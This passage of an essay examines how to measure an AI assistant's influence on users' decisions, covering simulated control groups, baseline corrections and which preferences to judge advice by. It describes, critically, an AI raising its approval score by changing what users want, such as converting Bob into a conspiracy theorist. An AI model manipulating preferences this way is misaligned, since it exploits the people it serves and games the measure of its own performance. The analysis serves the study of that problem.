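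The score also assumes that people would have pursued the same goals without AI, but some of METR's developers might never have started certain tasks. And it doesn't measure AI's influence on decisions. A developer can let AI do most of the typing and still make every important choice. A chatbot could also persuade Ruth to resign without saving her any work.

### Simulated users as a control group

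Researchers could also replace the control group with a language model, by describing each user to it and asking what that person would decide without the assistant. This would be cheap, and nobody would have to give up a chatbot. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well such simulations match real people. In the largest comparison it cites, covering 156 studies, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where real people had shown none.

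At those rates, simulation would be a poor way to find out whether an assistant has any influence. Suppose researchers simulate 100 assistants, 20 of which change people's decisions. They would find an effect for about 16 of those 20, but also for about 66 of the 80 that have none, so only about a fifth of their positive results would be correct.

Simulations are also better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports this from a study in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines with or without AI feedback on their credibility. The simulated participants also didn't reliably show how strongly the effect varied between groups. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulations gave the right direction in five of six comparisons between groups of people making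 a joint decision. The researchers suggest using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people, which seems sensible. In the investor's case, though, knowing that the assistant increased caution wouldn't show whether it induced a shift of 4 points or 12.

Simulating both the users and the control group has a deeper problem. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a language model fills in whatever its instructions leave out, and does so after seeing the treatment. Suppose researchers tell it to play a 34-year-old woman who is unhappy at work. If a chatbot then talks to her about taking risks, the model may imagine someone with savings and no children. If the chatbot talks about the weather, the model may imagine someone with a mortgage and two children. The two simulated women are then different people despite sharing a description, so the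 comparison loses the benefit of randomization.

Researchers can check for this by asking about something the treatment can't change. If 30% of the simulated women in one condition have children and 50% in the other, something has gone wrong, because a conversation about resigning can't change whether someone has children. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about traits such as race and political party, and found differences between conditions for most of the models they tested. Specifying more about each person in advance often reduced the differences. Details closely related to the experiment helped most, while general ones such as income and education sometimes increased the differences.

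Hullman and colleagues see more promise in combining simulations with real participants. In a simple version,

corrected average = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) in the control group

Suppose 10,000 investors average a score of 62 with the assistant, and a language model predicts they would have averaged 58 without it. The researchers also randomly assign 200 investors to go without the assistant. The model predicts 58 for them too, but they average 60. The corrected baseline is 60, so the induced drift is 2 points instead of 4.

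This method still needs a control group, but it can make a small one more useful. If the predictions explained a fifth of the variation in people's answers, researchers would need roughly a fifth fewer people to get the same precision. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour varies so much.

### Earlier, natural or present preferences

Even a perfect trial with a control group cannot establish which preferences to judge a decision by. Suppose such a trial confirms the investor's three scores, and each score is also the percentage of savings they would want in the cautious investment. They put in 62%. That is 12 points too much by their earlier preferences, 4 points too much by the preferences they would have had without the assistant, and exactly right by their present preferences.

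Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. They describe a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as θ. Each state has its own reward function, R, which scores what the AI does, and the AI's actions can change the state. To add up the scores over time, someone has to choose which states count:

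| Preferences to judge by | Score for the AI's action at time t |
|---|---|
| Earlier | R with the initial state, θ₀ |
| Without the AI | Average of R over the states the person might have been in at time t if the AI had done nothing |
| Held at the time | R with the actual state, θₜ |
| Held at the end | R with the final state |

The best argument for using earlier preferences is that the AI had no part in forming them. They also let people protect themselves from later temptation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. When she later asks for fast food, her earlier preference gives the assistant a reason to refuse.

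The main objection to relying on earlier preferences is that people may change their minds for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that judged everything by a client's first session could encourage the unhealthy habits of thought the client came with. Earlier preferences also become outdated, as first answers do in a long experiment. Following them can even turn a person into someone who rejects them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

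Judging advice by the preferences people would have had without the AI allows for natural change. An evaluator can accept the 8 of the 12 points that came from the investor's own experience and still question the 4 that the assistant added. This prevents the assistant from justifying its advice with preferences it created.

But preferences that develop without AI aren't always better. Someone left alone might fall for a fraud that an assistant would have warned them about. People also use tutors and therapists in order to change, and this standard gives an AI no credit for helping them want something better than they otherwise would have. It is also the hardest standard to apply. Carroll and colleagues assume an "inaction policy" under which the AI does nothing, but accept that this policy is hard to specify in practice.

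People have to live with their decisions, and they may know more than they did before, so there is a case for going by their present preferences. Overruling an adult because they used to want, or would have wanted, something else can be disrespectful.

But an assistant can then earn approval by changing what people approve of. In another of the paper's examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate the first one, so it scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. After three, the total is +100, so an AI that judges each moment by Bob's preferences at the time scores higher by converting him. If only his final preferences count, his original objection is left out of the calculation.

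Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that avoids choosing between the standards. The AI may influence someone only if, in every state of mind they could end up in, they would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Suppose the investor's three scores represent the only possible states. Advice that raises the cautious share from 58% to 62% fails, because the investor who wanted 50% would consider the change worse. Finding the same investment with lower fees passes, because the investor would welcome it in all three states. But the rule often permits no influence at all, and in Bob's case the AI may only leave him alone.

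We can't determine mathematically which standard is right, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If we replace the conspiracy theories with classical music, Bob's scores stay the same, but many people would be glad that he had learned to enjoy it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also treats the question as open until someone makes an assumption about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

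Why a preference changed may matter more than when. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should respect changes that come from reflection or new values and ignore those caused by tiredness or inattention. They also point out that choices alone don't reveal which kind of change occurred. If Ruth now cares less about job security, we can't tell from her resignation whether she learned something about herself or was worn down by eight weeks of late-night conversations.
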